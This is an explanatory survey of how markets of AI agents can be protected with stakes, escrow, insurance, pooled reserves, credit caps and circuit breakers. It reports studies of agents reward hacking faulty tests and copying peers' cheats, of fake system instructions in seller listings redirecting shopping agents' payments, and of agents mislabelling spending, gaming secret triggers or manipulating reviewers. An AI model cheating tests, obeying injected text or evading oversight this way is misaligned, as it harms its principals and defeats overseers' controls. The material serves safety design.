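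Some jobs need no trusted judge because a contract can check the result. The same survey tested an escrow for computing a document's fingerprint, in which the contract computed the fingerprint itself and compared it with the one delivered. But the contract then repeats the work the client is paying for, and most purchases have no single right answer to compare against.

Where judgement is necessary, attackers may try to corrupt the evaluator. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes providers that bribe the evaluator or secretly run it themselves, and attackers that register many evaluators to improve their chance of selection. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread suggests that evaluators should post stakes too, and notes that this works only if the evaluator would lose more than it could gain from corruption. A $100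 stake may be too small for an evaluator that judges fifty $20 jobs at once, because it controls $1,000.

### How large a stake has to be

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller that can abandon its identity. In each period, the seller either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money customers have entrusted to it and starts again with a poor reputation. Reputation is a form of capital, because a better score and a longer record bring in more business. A good reputation therefore increases the seller's future fees, but also the amount it can steal today.

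Write v for the value of the business the seller handles in a period, f for its fee as a share of v, and θ for the share it could steal. A dollar earned one period later is worth β dollars today, K is the cost of starting again, and W is what the new identity's future income is worth today. If reputation changes very slowly, the two choices are worth

honest work = f × v / (1 − β)

theft = θ × v − K + W

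Reputation alone keeps the seller honest as long as honest work is worth at least as much as theft. A stake *s*, which the seller forfeits if it steals, lowers the value of theft by *s*. It also lowers the value of honest work, because the seller can't use the money elsewhere. If locking up a dollar costs *a* dollars per period, the honest seller loses *a* × *s* each period.

The table applies these formulas to the paper's main settings, in which the fee is 6% and a thief can take 70%. It assumes the best possible reputation brings in $1,000 of business per period. Starting again then costs $50, and a new identity attracts $10 of business. Locking up money costs 3% per period.

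| Business per period | β | Stake | Value of honest work | Value of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.95 | none | $1,200 | $661 |
| $1,000 | 0.90 | none | $600 | $655 |
| $400 | 0.90 | none | $240 | $235 |
| $1,000 | 0.90 | $100 | $570 | $555 |

At β = 0.95, each dollar of business is worth $1.20 to the seller in present and future fees, but the seller would gain only 70 cents by stealing, so it becomes more trustworthy as its business grows. At β = 0.9, the fees are worth only 60 cents, so the seller stays honest while it is small and steals once its business exceeds $446 per period. Gatta and colleagues prove that, without a stake and with slowly changing reputation, whether growth makes a seller more or less trustworthy depends on whether θ, the gain from theft per dollar of business, is smaller or larger than f/(1 − β), the value of the fees per dollar.

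These results depend on the $50 cost of starting again. If a new identity cost nothing, even at β = 0.95 a seller with less than $266 of business per period would do better by stealing repeatedly. The $266 threshold probably overstates the danger from small sellers, because the simplified model gives them no chance to grow.

At β = 0.9, a stake of about $79 is enough to keep the largest seller honest. A seller that cares only about the current period, perhaps because its principal plans to close it down, needs a stake of about $608. No stake deters a hacker who has taken over someone else's agent, since the stake belongs to the owner, but it can still compensate the victims.

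Large stakes have drawbacks, though. At 3% per period, locking up $608 costs the seller $18 of its $60 fee. Gatta and colleagues also prove that honest sellers never put in more effort when the required stake rises, and may put in less, because each sale earns them less. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

Requiring a stake could even encourage theft. If locking up money cost 12% per period, a $600 stake would cost $72, more than the $60 fee, so honest work would lose money and more sellers might steal. Gatta and colleagues raise the possibility of such "over-staking" but leave it to future work. They assume that honest work always stays profitable. Under that assumption, and when reputation changes slowly, a larger stake never leads an honest seller to steal.

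### One stake and fifty counterparties

The model treats all of a seller's customers as one, but in a real market each customer has to judge how well a stake protects it. Suppose an agent serves 50 counterparties, each with 20 units at risk. The agent could take 1,000 units in total.

| Arrangement | Money the agent locks up | Counterparties' total loss | Who bears it | Agent's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
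| Full collateral | 1,000 | 0 | The agent | 0 |
| One shared stake of 100 | 100 | 900 | Each counterparty loses 18 | 900 |
| Bilateral limits of 20, no collateral | 0 | 1,000 | Each counterparty loses 20 | 1,000 |

The figures in the table are based on the counterparties dividing the stake equally. If the first to claim are paid in full instead, five recover everything and the other 45 lose 20 each.

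Full collateral gives the best protection, but the agent needs 1,000 units before it can do this much business, which excludes honest newcomers without capital. With bilateral limits, the agent needs no capital up front, but its counterparties bear the whole loss. Escrow also prevents the loss if the evaluator is honest, but it locks up 1,000 units of the counterparties' money, instead of the agent's, until each job is finished.

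The shared stake is the easiest to misjudge. Each counterparty sees a stake five times its own exposure, but that stake covers only a tenth of the total exposure. If all 50 relied on it and raised their limits to 100, the agent could take 5,000, and the stake would cover 2% of that. *Sluice* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in Bitcoin's Lightning network. In its example, a user backs four links with one reserve of 16 units, tells each partner that it has drawn nothing elsewhere, and draws 16 on every link, or 64 in total.

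Dividing the stake in advance would solve this. Each counterparty could safely risk the 2 units reserved for it, but most trades of 20 would then be impossible, even when nobody else was using the stake. On three snapshots of the Lightning network, Wu and colleagues found that dividing a reserve in advance lost 16% to 67% of the improvement in payment success that a shared reserve could bring.

Capping the agent's total exposure at 100 would be more flexible, because any five counterparties could then have 20 units at risk at once, but someone would have to track the total. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, would base such caps on tests of how reliably each agent follows its constraints, but does not specify how bonds or escrow would enforce them. Canada's banks also secured all their limits with a single pledge, and relied on the central bank to pay if several members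 failed together.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

Escrow protects a fee that the buyer can hold back until the work is done. Some jobs require the buyer to hand over more than the fee at the start. An agent that exchanges currency, for example, must receive the money first. In April 2026, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, which keeps the fee in escrow and adds optional insurance for the rest. In their example, a user named Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

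1. Andy's software assistant and the agent agree on a fee of $2, and both sign the terms.
2. The assistant puts the $2 in escrow.
3. The agent asks an underwriter, which acts as the insurer, to cover the job. The underwriter asks for a premium of 20 cents and $1 of collateral. Andy pays the premium, and the agent deposits the collateral.
4. The assistant approves the release of the $10, and either Andy or the underwriter must approve it as well. The agent then receives the money.
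5. The agent exchanges the money through a bank and submits the receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreed terms. If the agent has met them, it receives its fee and gets its collateral back. Otherwise, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss from the underwriter, up to the limit of the cover.

If Andy declines the premium or the agent refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy accepts the whole risk.

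If the agent keeps the $10 and the policy covers all of it, the collateral covers $1 of the loss and the underwriter pays the other $9, so Andy loses only the 20-cent premium. On these terms, the underwriter breaks even if one job in 45 fails this way. It therefore has to predict how often an unknown agent will fail, and a wrong prediction costs it more with every job it covers.

Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs of this kind. The median job involved about $55 and 15% failed on average, though neither figure comes from real markets. Users bought cover when they expected to lose more than the premium. Agents refused to post collateral more often when the underwriter demanded more of it. Half of the users whose agents refused went ahead without cover.

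When the underwriter knew every agent's true failure rate and charged only its expected losses, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. Adding 10% to the premium left it $3,419 ahead. When it doubled the premium, users covered only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The collateral demands also stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, which reduced failures by 12% to 23%.

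Users' losses fell most when the underwriter performed worst. An underwriter that overlooked every risk charged no premium, and 82% of jobs had cover. Settings like this cut users' losses by up to 91% but left the underwriter $67,483 in debt. The simulation assumes that the underwriter keeps paying claims while in debt, which a real one could not do.

The loss figures also leave out the premiums that users paid. An underwriter that charges premiums equal to its expected losses collects as much from users as it pays them, on average. Users' net gain then comes from the agents' collateral and from the risky jobs that never went ahead. Insurance still protects individual users from large losses, but it doesn't remove the cost of failures.

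Simulated jobs fail independently, which may make an underwriter look safer than it is. If a thousand agents ran on the same language model and one malicious message could hijack them all, the underwriter would face all their claims at once.

### AgentBank: pooling the money agents hold

A wallet has to hold enough for its agent's busiest day, so a large part of the money sits idle. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank made of smart contracts that pools this money. An owner deposits a stablecoin and gives each agent a mandate to spend from the account within set limits. When one customer pays another, the bank only changes their balances. It keeps part of the deposits as a reserve for payments to outsiders and lends the rest at interest.

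In simulations run by its designers, the AgentBank prototype needed 52% to 77% less idle money than separate wallets for 1,000 agents, ten to an owner. Owners could get part of this saving without a bank by letting their ten agents share an account, which cut idle money by 23% to 46%. Pooling helps less when agents tend to spend at the same time.

The mandates also limit what a thief can take with an agent's stolen key. Suppose a mandate allows spending up to A in each window of length w, and the owner cancels it a time T after the theft. If B is all the money available in the account during that time, then

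loss ≤ the smaller of B and A × (T/w rounded up + 1).

The bound includes the extra window because the theft may begin partway through one. With a limit of $20 a day and $500 in the account, a thief who has the key for 36 hours can take at most $60, and only by paying recipients that the mandate allows. Xiang and colleagues note that a programmable wallet with spending rules can enforce the same bound.

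### The April 2026 freeze

A bank that lends out deposits may be unable to get the money back in time to meet withdrawals. On 18 April 2026, hackers exploited the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO, and users rushed to withdraw from Aave, a lending service on Ethereum. The cash available in Aave's main USDC pool fell from $534 million to less than $25,000. For four days, lenders with $1.89 billion in the pool could not withdraw.

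Xiang and colleagues replayed the two weeks from 18 April with a simulated AgentBank that had lent its money to this pool and whose customers withdrew 10% or 25% of their deposits within a day. For comparison, they simulated agents that kept all their money in the pool and withdrew some whenever they had to pay. They counted a payment as failed if it did not go through within 24 hours.

| | Yearly return in normal times | Failed payments, 10% withdrawn | Failed payments, 25% withdrawn |
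|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with all their money in the pool | 4.7% | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| AgentBank with a 10% reserve | 4.2% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| AgentBank with a 30% reserve | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |

In normal times, a 5% reserve was enough to settle 99% of payments to outsiders immediately, so a bank that set its reserve by those times would have held far too little. The results in the table are also optimistic because AgentBank could withdraw all the cash left in the pool. When it received only its proportional share of about 1% and 10% of deposits were withdrawn, failures rose from zero to 5.1% with a 15% reserve and to 0.8% with a 30% reserve. A 40% reserve still prevented all failures.

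In this replay, money was delayed but not lost. If the bank's loans go bad, customers have a reason to withdraw before others do. Suppose the bank loses 5% of its assets and keeps paying withdrawals in full. Once customers have withdrawn half of all deposits, those who remain can recover only 90% of their money. When withdrawals reach 90% of deposits, the remaining customers can recover only half.

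Software agents would claim a pooled reserve before human owners could react. Xiang and colleagues assumed that automated customers typically react within a minute and human owners within six hours. Under that assumption, the automated customers claimed the entire reserve within 27 seconds of the loss becoming public, long before a manager could have suspended withdrawals.

AgentBank's rules therefore cut every payout to outsiders in proportion to the loss, so everybody recovers 95%. This works only if the bank's accounts show the loss at once. With a delay of 30 minutes, the early withdrawals still went out in full, and human owners recovered 90%. Owners can limit this risk by depositing less, since they can't lose more than their account balance if the bank fails.

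## Google DeepMind's sandboxed agent markets, and harms a payment cap misses

Credit limits, ratings and stakes protect the parties to a deal. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied how to design a whole market of AI agents so that its failures do not spread beyond it. They propose many kinds of limits on transactions, but none on how much one agent may owe another particular agent.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. A fully sealed market would be useless, because nobody outside could benefit from it. In a fully permeable one, agents take part in the human economy, much as x402 buyers do when they pay strangers in digital dollars.

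Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable market to emerge unless people deliberately design something else. They fear a repeat of the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money, would be a partial barrier. No company could create such a barrier alone, because permeability depends on what everybody does.

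### Four layers of protection

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents that buy skills from each other. Testing each model separately would miss it, so they propose making the market itself safe with four layers of protection.

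| Layer | Main measures | Limits on transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Identities tied to legal owners, reputation, tamper-proof records | Circuit breakers, small taxes on interactions, stakes, human checks on payments |
| Safety of each agent | Security standards for entry, reliable shutdown | No trading until the agent passes local safety checks |
| Monitoring | Real-time tracking, simulated attacks, independent human overseers | Overseers can step in and stop activity |
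| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, international standards | Taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power |

A circuit breaker slows or stops trading when it detects warning signs, such as a sudden jump in transactions. It might first restrict only the fastest agents, and in an emergency it could pause all non-essential activity. The small taxes would make it expensive to flood other agents with offers. Most of these measures limit the speed or total volume of trade rather than one party's exposure to another.

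Agents could learn to keep their activity just below a known trigger, so the proposal recommends triggers that change and stay secret. A credit limit does not have to be secret, because it caps the loss even if the borrower knows it.

Tomašev and colleagues want several layers of safeguards because they doubt any one measure would be enough. Suppose there are four layers and each misses one attack in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four layers rely on the same language model and the same trick defeats them all, one attack in ten gets through.

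### When an honest creditor fails

The loss bound for credit networks holds only if honest participants can pay their debts. Suppose A has borrowed the full $8 that B allows, B owes C $10, and B has $5 of its own. B will have $13 if A repays, which is enough to pay C. But if A disappears, B can pay only $5, and C loses the other $5.

| | A repays | A defaults | A defaults and B sells assets cheaply |
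|---|---|---|---|
| B receives from A | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| B raises from its own assets | $5 | $5 | $2 |
| B pays C | $10 | $5 | $2 |
| B's loss | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| C's loss | $0 | $5 | $8 |
| Total loss | $0 | $8 | $11 |

In the last column, B holds its $5 as prepaid computing time, which it can resell for only $2, so the total loss exceeds the $8 that A took. If C cannot absorb its share, it fails too and passes part of the loss to its own creditors.

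Debts often run in circles, so what B can pay C may depend on what C pays B. Under the usual rule, described in the World Federation of Exchanges' *Clearing financial networks*, each party pays in full if it can and otherwise pays its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, Eisenberg and Noe (2001) proved that there is always a set of payments consistent with everyone's debts, and that under mild conditions there is only one. They also gave an efficient method for finding it. Somebody who knew every debt could use this method to work out who would fail if A defaulted. B can't do this alone, because it sees only its own accounts.

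Spreading loans over many lenders can stop a chain of defaults or make it worse. Suppose ten agents each hold a $10 reserve and fail if they lose more than that, and a borrower defaults on $80. If the borrower owes each agent $8, they all survive. Now suppose the borrower owes the whole $80 to the first agent, which owes $80 to the second, and so on. The first agent can pay only $10, the second only $20, and seven agents fail before the eighth pays in full.

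But if the default is $200, ten lenders that share the loss equally lose $20 each, and all of them fail. If two agents had made all the loans and owed nothing to the other eight, only those two would fail, and their outside creditors would bear the rest of the loss.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved a similar result for a model of banks whose total debts and claims are all equal. When shocks are small, the safest network is one in which every bank spreads its debts equally over all the others, and a ring is the most fragile. When shocks exceed a certain size, dense networks spread the damage, and networks divided into clusters with little debt between the clusters are safer.

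Low bilateral limits push borrowers towards a dense network of loans, because anyone who wants to borrow a lot must use many lenders. This protects the network when one small borrower fails, but may not when a large one does. In simulations of Canada's payment system, no single bank's default caused a second bank to fail, but supervisors required those banks to hold capital, and nobody requires this of AI agents.

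### When many agents fail together

Agents can also fail together without owing each other anything, because they run on the same model or react to the same message. Suppose B lends $8 to each of 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance of defaulting each day. B loses an average of $8 a day. If the defaults are independent, B loses more than $40 on fewer than one day in a thousand. If all 100 agents run on one model and fail together, B loses $800 on one day in a hundred. No borrower exceeds its credit limit in either case, but losing $800 in one day may bankrupt B.

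*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated this problem for a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company wanted no more than $250,000 at risk in total. A supplier's price alert then made buying attractive to all the agents at once. Each order passed its own check, but together the orders exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, putting an average of 2.4 times the limit at risk. That average rose to 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000.

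A shared budget solved the problem in the simulation. Before each purchase, software estimated the loss the company might be unable to recover, and refused the purchase if the total would exceed $250,000. Actual exposure stayed near half the limit, however many agents there were. All the routine purchases before the alert went through, but only 14% of those triggered by the alert did.

Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once losses reached the limit. With instant information, exposure ended 3% above the limit. With information delayed by 50 time steps, the length of the whole burst of buying, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit, almost as high as with no breaker. The breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* might react sooner, because they respond to warning signs such as a surge in transactions rather than to losses.

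The shared budget failed when its estimates were wrong. In one test, the price alert also cut the average share of money the company could recover, from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the software's accounts still showed the company within the limit.

Mohammadi tested whether real agents react alike by analysing public records of agents that encountered the same malicious instruction while working on different tasks. For the 35 instructions with enough data, an average of 84% of agents took the same outside action. One planted message could therefore make many borrowers act against the same lender at once.

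### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents may also learn misconduct from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

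Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, in which code that passed the tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
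|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave single agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

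An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

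These were coding tasks without money or debts, so they do not show that agents default because others have. They do give lenders a reason to be careful with tests of a single agent, because the agent may behave differently after it sees others get away with cheating. A public record of sellers that were paid for worthless work might also encourage cheating, even if it included the buyers' complaints.

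The large differences between models suggest that a lender could reduce its risk by lending to agents that run on different models. But in an open market, the lender would have trouble checking which model a borrower uses.

### Harm that leaves the accounts balanced

A credit limit caps only unpaid debt. Suppose agent A borrows $8 from agent B to buy computing time, leaks the medical records of its principal's customers, and repays B the next day. B has lost nothing and may raise A's limit. The customers had no part in setting that limit, and their losses aren't recorded in anyone's accounts.

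Buyers can also lose money without any default. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. If sellers used this method to add half a cent to each of the 420,000 daily x402 payments, buyers would lose about $2,100 a day. Every seller would still deliver, and under AgentValve the higher prices would even earn them more capacity.

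Payment limits can create privacy problems. AgentValve keeps its links on a public blockchain, so competitors may be able to work out who buys from whom. A seller that knew a buyer's budget could also raise its price to match. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a buyer prove it has enough money without revealing its budget.

One way to deal with harm to third parties is to charge for it. In an example from *Distributional AGI Safety*, agents pay a fee to add material to a shared database. The fee is high if 95% of the material duplicates what is already there, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Somebody has to estimate the damage to set the fee, though, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates are sometimes useful.

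Leaks and service failures are even harder to price. Mohammadi suggests that a company may need separate budgets for financial losses, exposed data and outages, because these harms have no common unit. A limit on access would protect medical records better than a limit on spending. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, that determines which databases it can read.

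Some harm comes from the combined actions of many agents, and Reid and colleagues warn that no single organisation's controls may be able to address it. Tomašev and colleagues propose holding a group of agents liable as a single entity, much as the law treats a company. This would give victims somebody to sue, but only if investigators could establish which agents belonged to the group and who owned them.

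### Who sets the limits

An attacker that persuades B's agent to raise A's limit from $8 to $800 raises B's maximum loss a hundredfold without breaking any rule. The protection therefore depends on how easily others can manipulate the agent that sets the limits.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models resist manipulation when they shop in a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers. Customers' agents bought meals or building work from businesses that other agents ran. Some businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions, such as false awards, invented reviews and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others included fake system instructions that told the buyer's agent to choose them.

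Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was somewhat vulnerable to the most forceful fake instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and fake instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

Even models that resisted manipulation tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, buyers chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. So sellers gained more from answering quickly than from offering a better deal. A lending agent with the same habit might accept the first borrower's terms without waiting for safer ones.

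When the researchers gave buyers 100 search results instead of three, the value customers gained also fell, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 used only minimal reasoning in this test, which may have made its result worse.

These models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to how the best current models would behave. But Vaid's experiments show that a misleading record can still sway some newer models, and an open market will contain cheap, weak models too. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals, which would put a lender with a weak model at a disadvantage against a borrower with a strong one. No agent in these experiments had to set a credit limit, so it is unclear how often a borrower could talk a lender into a bad limit.

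### Total caps, fixed rules and human approval

B's principal can protect it by placing the limits in ordinary software that the language model cannot change. Suppose this software prevents any one borrower from owing B more than $8, and all borrowers together from owing it more than $40. B then has at most $40 at risk at once, whatever an attacker tells it and however many identities the attacker uses. The $40 cap also limits B's losses if all its borrowers run on one model and fail together. The drawback is that B can lend the full $8 to only five borrowers at a time.

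Mohammadi's shared budget follows the same principle. Software outside the agent classifies each action and estimates the possible loss, and it assigns any action it doesn't recognise to the most expensive category that might fit. When Mohammadi let dishonest agents describe final payments as refundable, the fleet exceeded its limit in 77% of runs. A total cap is therefore reliable only if the agents cannot choose how the software counts their spending.

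People can approve exceptions, though they can't check every one-cent purchase. In Mohammadi's simulation, the budget often ran out during the burst of buying and then blocked ordinary purchases. Letting an approver authorise up to 50 extra purchases per period restored 93% of the later trade, but added $75,000 of exposure that the approver had knowingly accepted. A lender could similarly let its agent lower limits freely but require a person to approve large increases.

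*Virtual Agent Economies* describes three levels of review. Automated overseers watch the market and flag suspicious activity, a second automated level can temporarily freeze accounts or payments, and human experts decide only the hardest cases. Bansal and colleagues also favour human involvement in high-stakes purchases. But *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that capable agents might manipulate human reviewers or overwhelm them with requests.

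A cap on a borrower's total debt would reduce the damage a single default can cause across the network, but both this cap and market-wide circuit breakers need a central operator. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over these central systems and disable the safeguards or turn them against other participants. B's own limit would still work, because B enforces it alone.
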